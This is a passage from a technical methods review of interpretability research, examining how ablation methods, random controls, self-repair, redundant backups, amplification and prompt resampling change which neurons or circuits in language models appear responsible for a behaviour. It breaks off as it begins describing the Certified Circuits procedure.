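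The rankings worked as expected with a different intervention, which Antverg and Belinkov call translation. To change a word from masculine to feminine, for example, they shifted each chosen neuron from its average value for masculine words towards its average for feminine ones. With 50 neurons shifted in layer 2 for Spanish, 49% of predictions were wrong, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same number to zero had given 1% and 0%. With translation, the original rankings always did better than the random and reversed ones, and the reversed ones had no effect.

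This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the size of each shift is proportional to the difference between the two averages. One of the three methods ranks neurons by that difference, so the neurons at the bottom of its list barely move. Reversing that ranking was almost certain to fail, even if shifting the bottom neurons as far as the top ones would have had an effect. A fair comparison would shift both groups by the same amount.

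### Swapping in activations from other questions

A random-unit control changes which units receive the intervention. Another control keeps the selected units but replaces their activations with those from other inputs of the same type. This tests the null hypothesis that the selected units carry no input-specific information. If the behaviour survives the swap, the units may still be necessary, but the model is not using them to distinguish one input from another.

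*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that a group of neurons can have a much larger effect than random ones and still fail this test. The paper builds on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. Yavuz ran similar experiments with groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, but did not test Goodfire's 18.

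The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers labelled A and B. Yavuz measured the margin, or how much the model favours the correct letter over the other. For each question, the 12 neurons came from two layers and included the six with the largest measured effect on the margin. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

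| Change | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| 12 random neurons set to zero | 0% |
| 12 selected neurons set to zero | 27% |
| Selected neurons given values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Selected neurons given values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |
| Selected neurons given their average over other capital questions | 0% |

The selected neurons also passed other common checks. Their individual effects added up almost perfectly to the effect of the group, and they had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, setting the original group to zero lowered the margin by 24%.

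The swaps had so little effect because the neurons' activations hardly varied between questions. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Setting a neuron to zero therefore removed a nearly constant signal that later parts of the network depend on for every question. It would be wrong to conclude from the ablation that these neurons store the capital of France.

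The swaps used only values from other capital questions in the same format, so they cannot rule out that the neurons carry information common to all these prompts, such as the need to answer with a letter. Testing this would require swapping in values from other types of prompt.

Researchers could test the grammar neurons in Llama 3 in a similar way. They could replace the neurons' activations with those from another sentence whose next word is the same part of speech, and then with those from a sentence whose next word is a different part of speech. If the neurons encode the part of speech, only the second swap should change the part of speech of the word the model predicts.

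### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In the second study, Yavuz asked how many of the selected neurons were needed and whether different ones would work instead. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that required two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". The study used the questions that each of three small models could answer correctly by a sufficient margin.

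For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped if the model then favours Simba over Scar. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz was able to test them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
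| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated text then begins with the first-step answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

In the 28 cases where the full group of 12 neurons flipped the answer, no more than eight were ever needed, and in 8 cases a single neuron was enough. The experiment's design set the group size at 12, so a localization percentage based on that number would overstate the share of neurons needed to flip the answer. In the *Lion King* example, the smallest subsets that flipped the answer had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models.

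In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. These subsets were sufficient in the weaker sense, in which the other units keep working as before, but not unique. There may be more alternatives, because the search covered only subsets of the 12 selected neurons.

#### How the model's confidence affects the result

Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher one. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, but this overstates the evidence because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B, and because the 28 cases repeat many questions across models.

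Two non-overlapping subsets of neurons can each flip the answer even if every group of neurons works in the same way. To flip the answer, a subset has to shift the model's preference by more than the original margin. If the neurons' effects add up and none of them pushes the other way, two such subsets can exist only if the full group shifts the preference by more than twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small. Finding them may therefore show that the intervention was stronger than necessary, and does not necessarily mean that the network contains two separate mechanisms. In practice, the effects were only roughly additive, so the factor of two is approximate.

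#### Specificity and sample size

Content swaps gave a different result here than in the first study. When Yavuz gave the neurons activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin fell by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, so these neurons are sensitive to the content of the question. But activations from the matching first-step question lowered the margin by 152% to 189%, so roughly half of that larger drop may come from disrupting the original answer instead of supplying the new one. The groups were also fairly specific to their own questions. When Yavuz used one question's neurons to patch another question in the same way, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

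The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model. For Qwen3-1.7B, nine of 11 generated answers began with the first-step answer, which is compatible with a true rate from 48% to 98%. Yavuz checked only four of the smaller subsets by generating text, all for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, and all four contained the same two neurons. The evidence for non-overlapping subsets therefore comes only from the margin. After review, Yavuz stopped counting exact ties as flips, which reduced the number of Qwen3-1.7B questions with non-overlapping subsets from four to three.

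For each question, Yavuz drew only one random set, matched by layer. A single draw cannot give a p-value below 0.5, so it provides little evidence about how unusual the selected neurons are for any particular question. Across all questions and models, though, none of the 32 random sets flipped an answer, while 28 of the 32 selected sets did. This is strong evidence that the selection procedure finds neurons with much larger effects than random ones. Some random sets might still flip answers, because with no flips in 32 draws, the true rate could be as high as 9%.

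## How units are switched off or turned up

The same unit can look essential or irrelevant depending on what a researcher replaces its activation with. This choice can change a localization percentage even when the units, prompts and cutoff stay the same.

### Replacement values that a network never meets

Some units, such as Yavuz's capital-city neurons, have activations that stay close to a non-zero value. Zero ablation moves such a unit far outside its usual range, possibly to a value that later layers never received during training. If the output then changes, the model may have lost information it needed, or the later layers may be responding abnormally to an unfamiliar input.

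Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the effect of a misleading replacement spoofing. To separate them, they search for the constant value that changes the model's output least:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over prompts x

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Because a* is a constant, fixing the component at a* removes all the information it carried about the prompt. If another ablation that doesn't depend on the prompt does more damage, Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing.

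One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation must do the least damage by construction, but the size of the gap indicates that nearly nine-tenths of the typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing.

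A score threshold would therefore select more components under zero ablation than under optimal ablation. A top-k cutoff would select the same number under both methods, but the components could differ.

Optimal ablation can also miss components the model needs. If a component outputs the same indispensable value on every prompt, the replacement constant a* can equal that value, and the component will score zero. That score is correct as a measure of whether the component carries information about the prompt, but not of whether the model needs it.

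Patching doesn't guarantee realistic activations either. Suppose that on real inputs, the activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that one run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that exhaustive patching produces such combinations for almost any shape of natural distribution. They also measured shifts away from natural activations with three common intervention methods.

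A shift caused by patching is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it could activate a normally idle pathway that happens to produce the expected behaviour. The researcher would then conclude that the patched units are sufficient for the behaviour, although the model doesn't normally produce it that way.

### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on one scale. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. For a given neuron, a dose of +1 is its normal activation on the statement, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. A replacement value v corresponds to the dose

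λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the average of the two.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5. Measured from the midpoint, this pushes the model towards "false" five times as strongly as the partner's value would, rather than only removing the neuron's signal. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +5 and strengthens the correct answer. With activations of 5.1 and 4.9, the doses would be −50 and +50. The strength of the intervention therefore varies from pair to pair in a way the researcher did not choose.

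The size of an intervention also affects how much of a behaviour a unit seems to account for. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues moved one feed-forward neuron to −1, and the model's preference for the correct verdict fell by 52.7%. The intervention replaced evidence for the correct verdict with evidence against it, so the drop does not show that 0.0002% of the feed-forward neurons account for half of the effect. If the effect is proportional to the size of the intervention, moving the neuron to its neutral midpoint would have lowered the preference by only about 26%.

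### Self-repair makes units look less important

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed one, biases the count in the other direction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

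If later layers restore 70% of a unit's contribution after the unit is switched off, the measured effect is only 30% of that contribution. A unit then has to contribute about 3.3 times the score threshold to pass it. If the number of units that contribute more than an amount d is proportional to 1/d, the search would find only 30% of the units whose contributions exceed the threshold.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing individual attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Some of it happens without any backup unit, because a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before computing its final scores. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains.

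A small amplification can hide much of a head's contribution. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the removed head contributed 0.5, and the remaining stream is amplified by 2%. The change in the score is

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

More than half of the head's contribution is hidden. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this amplification accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. In one head they examined, it occurred on every token they analysed under zero ablation and on 91% under resampling. Zero ablation can therefore also make a unit look less important than it is.

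Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair will rarely change which components look important, because a few matter far more than the rest. They add that self-repair may cause researchers to wrongly include or exclude borderline components. These errors can change a localization percentage, which depends on how many units pass the cutoff.

### Two units that back each other up

Suppose neurons A and B from the earlier toy case back each other up imperfectly. The table shows how strongly the model prefers the correct answer.

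| Neurons switched off | Preference for the correct answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| A | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Switching off neurons A and B together lowers the preference by 2.5, although their separate effects add up to only 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, a search that tests one neuron at a time selects neither. Another search tests the neurons in turn and leaves off any whose effect is below the cutoff. If it starts with A, it leaves A off. Switching off B then lowers the preference from 2.8 to 0.5, so the search keeps B. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. A joint test selects both. The number of neurons counted as responsible is therefore zero, one or two, depending on the search.

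Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate and show that searches that remove units find it only in part or not at all. They propose also searching in the opposite direction, starting from a run without the behaviour and restoring one unit at a time. Restoring either A or B would bring the behaviour back, so this search finds both. It can miss units that work only in combination, which a removal search does find, so they run both searches. In GPT-2 small, removing circuits found with both searches did more damage than removing circuits of equal size found by removal alone.

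The name task has a real example of such backups. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small help copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The three heads are 2.1% of the model's 144, and the eleven are 7.6%. The smaller percentage covers the heads that help copy the name in the intact model, and the larger one also includes the backups.

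Gong and colleagues show that an idle backup head and an irrelevant head can get identical scores on the intact model, because removing either changes nothing. They therefore measured how much the effect of removing each head grew after they switched off the three main heads. This method ranked a known backup above another head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because earlier researchers had identified the eight known backups by removing the main heads. But when they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the method did no better than chance, so it was detecting more than general disruption. Li and colleagues' repeated searches for refusal units use the same idea.

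Some apparent backups are already active in the intact model. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the predicted name's score and lower it less when the copying heads are off.

Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in their true-or-false task. They fitted a straight line to each unit's contribution to the correct verdict:

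contribution = b + γ · λ

Here λ is the dose applied to the one or two neurons that carry most of the signal, and b and γ are constants. Of 81 units that could respond to those neurons, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that their contributions shifted toward the correct verdict as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well.

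If self-repair generally works this way, removing a unit weakens existing opposition to it rather than switching on a backup. A search that keeps only units with positive effects in the intact model will miss many of the opposing units. The evidence comes mainly from one task, measured at a single token, and from units that the researchers chose because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

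### Why amplification asks a different question

Some researchers turn units up instead of removing them, because other units can take over for a removed unit and hide the effect of its removal. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason for steering learned features, since amplifying a feature shows what it can do even when others carry the same behaviour. But amplification can overcount the units responsible for a behaviour, because a unit that can steer the behaviour does not necessarily produce it under normal conditions.

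Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found a feed-forward neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B that switches the model's output from English to Chinese when amplified. It did so on all 12 prompts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Yet the neuron was in the bottom few percent when Liu ranked neurons by gradient.

The gradient measures only the effect of a very small change in activation. Suppose that changing a neuron's activation by t changes the behaviour by t². The slope at t = 0 is zero, so the neuron gets the lowest possible gradient score. A change of 0.1 has an effect of 0.01, but a change of 3 has an effect of 9. Liu argues that neurons like the language switch work this way, and that their effect becomes visible only when the change is large.

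To compare doses across neurons, Liu divides the length of the vector that the intervention adds to the residual stream by the length of the stream itself. If this ratio is g and the two vectors are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the new stream and the neuron's output direction is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The cosine is usually close to 0 in normal operation. The model typically switches language at a cosine of about 0.3, which corresponds to g ≈ 0.31, so the intervention has to add a vector nearly a third as long as the residual stream. Amplifying randomly chosen neurons in the same model at a g of about 1.4 made its output repetitive or scrambled.

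Liu argues that the low ranking shows that gradients fail to find the neurons that control behaviour. But this neuron's low score may be correct if the question is which neurons normally determine the language. Researchers could help settle this by switching the neuron off and checking whether the model still answers in Chinese when it normally would.

Liu's scale would also improve random-unit controls for amplification, because researchers could match the random neurons to the selected ones on g and so push both equally hard.

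Removal and amplification can select different sets of units, and neither set need contain the other. Amplifying either A or B in the earlier example might strengthen the behaviour, although neither is necessary alone. Conversely, if the behaviour depends on a constant supplied by one neuron, but raising it further has no effect, removal would select that neuron and amplification would not. The two resulting percentages measure different things, so a difference between them is not evidence that either is wrong.

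### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The choice of ablation also affects how well a circuit seems to explain a behaviour. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested a circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped for the name task. Wang and colleagues had ablated everything outside the circuit and reported that 87% of the model's preference for the correct name remained.

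Miller and colleagues varied whether to ablate whole components or single connections, whether to use averages or resampled values, and whether to ablate at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score can exceed 100% if the ablated components include some that normally work against the correct answer. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination.

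The order of averaging can change the result. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

The ablation method can also determine which connections belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network that other researchers had built to calculate the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection supplies only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Both circuits are correct because the two methods test different things about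 the same network.

### Running every defensible analysis

When several methods are reasonable, researchers can run them all and report how much the results vary. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied it to the name task in GPT-2 small, using the software library released by Miller and colleagues. Mahale wanted to test whether circuits are consistent enough to serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

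Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

- seven search objectives;
- seven kinds of ablation;
- four ways of altering prompts to supply replacement values, for the five ablations that use them;
- four evaluation metrics;
- three cutoffs;
- two prompt formats;
- five random seeds.

This gave 18,480 planned analyses, which Mahale pre-registered before the main run began. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed, leaving 15,840 analyses. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

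The circuits found for one behaviour in one model contained between 10 and 10,000 of its 32,491 connections, or 0.03% to 31%. The particular combination of ablation and altered prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size. The kind of ablation by itself accounted for 4.4%, and the cutoff for 4.1%. The same kind of ablation could therefore produce a large circuit with one kind of altered prompt and a small one with another.

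#### How much the circuits overlap

The median overlap between two circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 4%. Most of this apparent disagreement could be due to differences in circuit size. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard index of only 0.1%. Based on the published counts for each size, the median would be just 5% even if every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one.

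The average, which is more informative, was 14%, whereas perfectly nested circuits of these sizes would average about 29%. The circuits therefore disagree substantially about which connections matter, but less than the median suggests.

#### How often the conclusions differ

Fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two analyses lead to different statements:

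F = 1 − Σ n(c) · (n(c) − 1) / (N · (N − 1))

Here n(c) is the number of analyses that led to statement c, and N is the total number of analyses. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum possible with nine statements was about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of analyses, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, from 28.5%. Mahale's loosest standard for usable evidence required 80% agreement on one statement.

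The two leading statements may be compatible, although Mahale calls them contradictory. The few strongest connections could lie in late layers while most of the weaker ones lie in early layers. A short list of the strongest connections would then contain mostly late-layer connections, while a long list would contain mostly early-layer ones.

No single choice explains the disagreement. Using the same evaluation metric throughout would lower the flip rate to 59.4%, and standardising any other choice would lower it by about three points at most. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers it much more, to 27.5%.

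#### Comparison with random circuits of the same size

Mahale also replaced each circuit with the same number of random connections and applied the same rules. Across all sizes, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, lower than the discovered circuits' rate, so they seemed more consistent. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with flip rates of 42.3% for random circuits and 27.5% for discovered ones.

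| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The first comparison was misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model. All such circuits lead to the same statement, so their consistency is uninformative.

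The reversal doesn't hold at every size. Discovered circuits were more consistent up to 200 connections and less consistent between 500 and 2,000. The overall figure mostly reflects circuits with 10 connections, which make up more than half of the same-size pairs. The largest discovered circuits also lower the average disagreement, because they can lead to only one statement. Without the two largest sizes, discovered circuits of equal size disagree in about 45% of pairs.

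The circuits differ in what they do as well as in which connections they contain, so they are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Mahale checked which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

#### Discarded analyses and scope

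No circuit met the cutoff in 52.3% of the analyses that ran, so the study discarded them. It kept almost every analysis that used comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage from removing a circuit, but discarded 63% to 78% of those that used the other three metrics. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

This imbalance probably did not cause the high flip rate. The published figures imply that pairs of analyses with different metrics disagreed about 81% of the time, and an even mix of metrics would have produced more of these pairs. Counting "no circuit found" as a tenth possible conclusion would lower the flip rate only to about 67%. It is still unclear what the discarded analyses would have found under a looser cutoff.

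The study covers one small model and one task, so its figures can't be applied to current models or to behaviours such as hallucination. Mahale has pre-registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a similarly small model from a different family. The figures also depend on weighting every combination equally. A researcher looking for a tiny set of connections responsible for a behaviour would probably reject a circuit containing 31% of the network, yet circuits of that size make up 27% of the results.

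## Variation across prompt samples, repeated runs and training seeds

A localization study can select a different set of units each time researchers run it, even if they settle every choice in advance, because several of its steps are random. A seed is a number that fixes the outcome of a random process, so the meaning of "stable across five seeds" depends on which process the researchers repeated.

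| What the seed fixes | What stable results show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the researcher draws | The result does not depend on these particular prompts | Whether it holds for other kinds of prompt |
| Random steps in the analysis | The computation has settled on an answer | Whether other prompts would give the same answer |
| Which words the model generates | The result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky answer | Whether it holds for other questions |
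| How the model's training starts and proceeds | Training of this kind tends to produce the result | Whether the units selected in any one copy are the right ones |

Prompt seeds need not matter much: they explained little of the disagreement in Mahale's grid of analyses.

The seed for generated text matters most when the model's answers supply the labels. H-Neurons (Gao et al.) kept a trivia question only if the model answered it correctly all ten times or incorrectly all ten times. A question that the model answers correctly 93% of the time has about a one-in-two chance of passing that filter (0.93¹⁰ = 0.48). Generating the answers again would replace many borderline questions, and a classifier trained on the new set might select different neurons.

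### Measuring the overlap between two selected sets

The Jaccard index is the number of units that two sets share divided by the total number of different units in the two sets. If two sets of 100 neurons have 50 in common, they contain 150 different neurons, so the index is 50/150, or 0.33. When two sets are the same size and have an index of J, each shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its units with the other. An index of 0.56 therefore means that each set shares 72% of its units with the other, and an index of 0.8 means 89%.

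Random sets also overlap. If two sets each contain k of N units, a member of the first has a probability of k/N of also being in the second, so they share k²/N units on average. The number in either set is then 2k − k²/N, which gives

J ≈ k / (2N − k)

| Share of the pool in each set | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| One third | 0.20 |
| One half | 0.33 |

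An overlap index of 0.2 is 400 times the chance level for sets containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, but equals the chance level for sets containing a third of them. Chance overlap also rises if the selection procedure favours certain layers. Two random sets of 459 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B have an expected index of 0.0005, or 0.016 if both sets come from the same layer.

### The bootstrap

A researcher usually has one set of prompts and wants to know how much the result would change with another. The bootstrap estimates this by resampling the prompts at hand. Given n prompts, the researcher draws one at random n times, putting each back before the next draw. Some prompts then appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher reruns the whole unit-selection procedure on the new dataset, then repeats both the resampling and the selection a hundred times or more.

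Suppose a study scores four units on five prompts and selects the two with the highest averages.

| Unit | Score on prompts 1–4 | Score on prompt 5 | Average | Bootstrap samples that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 100% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 74% |
| C | 0 | 14 | 2.8 | 26% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |

Unit C's average comes from a single prompt. C ranks above B whenever a bootstrap sample contains that prompt at least twice, which happens 26% of the time, and the selected set is then A and C instead of A and B. The average Jaccard index between the sets selected from two bootstrap samples is 0.74, yet every sample gives the same localization percentage, 50%.

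A score threshold can produce the same pattern, although it doesn't fix the number of units. Suppose 60 neurons in a pool of 100,000 score far above the threshold, and another 80 have true averages exactly on it. About half of the 80 pass with each new sample of prompts. If they pass independently, the total is 100, give or take four or five, so the percentage stays close to 0.1%. But any two samples both select only about 20 of the borderline neurons. The two sets then share 80 of the 120 neurons that appear in either, a Jaccard index of 0.67, and a fifth of the selected neurons change from one sample to the next. A steady percentage is therefore not evidence that a study has identified particular neurons.

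### How much circuits vary with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They looked for circuits made of connections for three tasks: the name task from the previous section, subject–verb agreement, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt.

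For the name and year tasks, they first measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts by patching in the connection's value from an altered prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its average effect. They then estimated the same effects with gradients, much as Han and colleagues did for neurons. These estimates were smaller and varied less in absolute terms, but their standard deviation often exceeded their average.

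Méloux and colleagues conclude that it is hard to identify a stable circuit from a limited sample. But a large spread across prompts doesn't by itself make an average unreliable. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average. Connections near the cutoff are harder to rank because their effects can be almost equal. If two effects truly differ by 2% and their errors are independent, about 39% of 100-prompt samples will put them in the wrong order. Getting the order right 97.5% of the time would take about 4,800 prompts. More prompts would not remove any systematic error in the gradient estimates.

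#### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

The researchers next repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
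| Names, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small probably reflects single-connection circuits, the size the paper lists for nearly every setting on that task. Without this row, the bootstrap average is about 0.50. On the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

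Surprisingly, the bootstrap gives the lowest overlap. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, because each consists of n independent draws. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But sampling noise affects new datasets too, so it can't explain why the bootstrap gives lower overlap than new datasets do, unless those datasets were larger or more uniform. Paraphrasing is a milder test if it keeps the names and years, since the samples then share much of their noise.

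The original and new datasets also seem to differ in how well circuits found on them reproduce the full model's answers. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's 66% of the time with bootstrap samples and 15% of the time with new datasets. The researchers take the high error under the bootstrap as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But a circuit found on the original data without resampling had an error of 65%, so resampling can't be the main cause. The gap in overlap may therefore come partly from the datasets. The high error means that much of the measured instability concerns circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

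The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. In the table, only the one-connection circuit would qualify.

#### Different settings on the same data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied settings such as the type of gradient estimate and the averaging method. They compared each circuit with a "median" circuit computed from all the settings, and some of the overlaps were close to zero. The numbers of shared connections in the next table are calculated from the published circuit sizes and overlap indices.

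| Model and task | Connections in the circuit | Connections in the median circuit | Shared | Jaccard index | Highest index possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 10 | 28 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 448 | 7 | 7 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

As in Mahale's grid, an index can be low only because the circuits differ in size. In the last row, for example, the larger circuit contains all seven members of the median circuit. But the circuits in the second row are similar in size and have almost no members in common.

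Another experiment varied the data and several settings at once, producing 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. The next table shows how often each of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in those circuits.

| Circuits that contain the connection | Connections | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 464 | 1.4% |
| At least 10% | 231 | 0.7% |
| At least 30% | 94 | 0.3% |
| More than 80% | 4 | 0.01% |

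(The paper's text gives seven for the last row, but its list of the most frequent connections contains only four above 80%.)

These counts imply an average circuit size of at least 42 connections. Random circuits of that size would have included more than 11,000 different connections in total. The circuits are therefore strongly concentrated in the same 1.4% of the model, but the localization percentage could be reported as 0.01% or 1.4%, depending on how consistently a connection must appear across searches to be counted.

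### Keeping only the units that recur

Instead of reporting one unstable set, researchers can keep the units that appear in most repetitions. The statisticians Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed this in 2010 under the name stability selection. It runs a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that the method selects in at least a share π of them. If the method does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to pick any irrelevant variable, the expected number of false selections is at most

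q² / ((2π − 1) · N)

Here q is the average number of variables selected per half, and N is the size of the pool. If a method selects 459 of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B each time and π is 0.9, the limit is about 0.6 false neurons.

The condition about irrelevant variables is doubtful for neurons. A method that favours highly active neurons will select the same ones from nearly every half of the data, whether or not they are related to the behaviour. Recurrence therefore rules out units selected because of a few unusual prompts, but not those selected because of a bias in the method.

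#### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a closely related procedure that also guarantees stability against a limited number of changes to the dataset. Their main tests look for the channels (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) with which ResNet-101, an image classifier, recognises a class such as crocodiles. The procedure has four steps:

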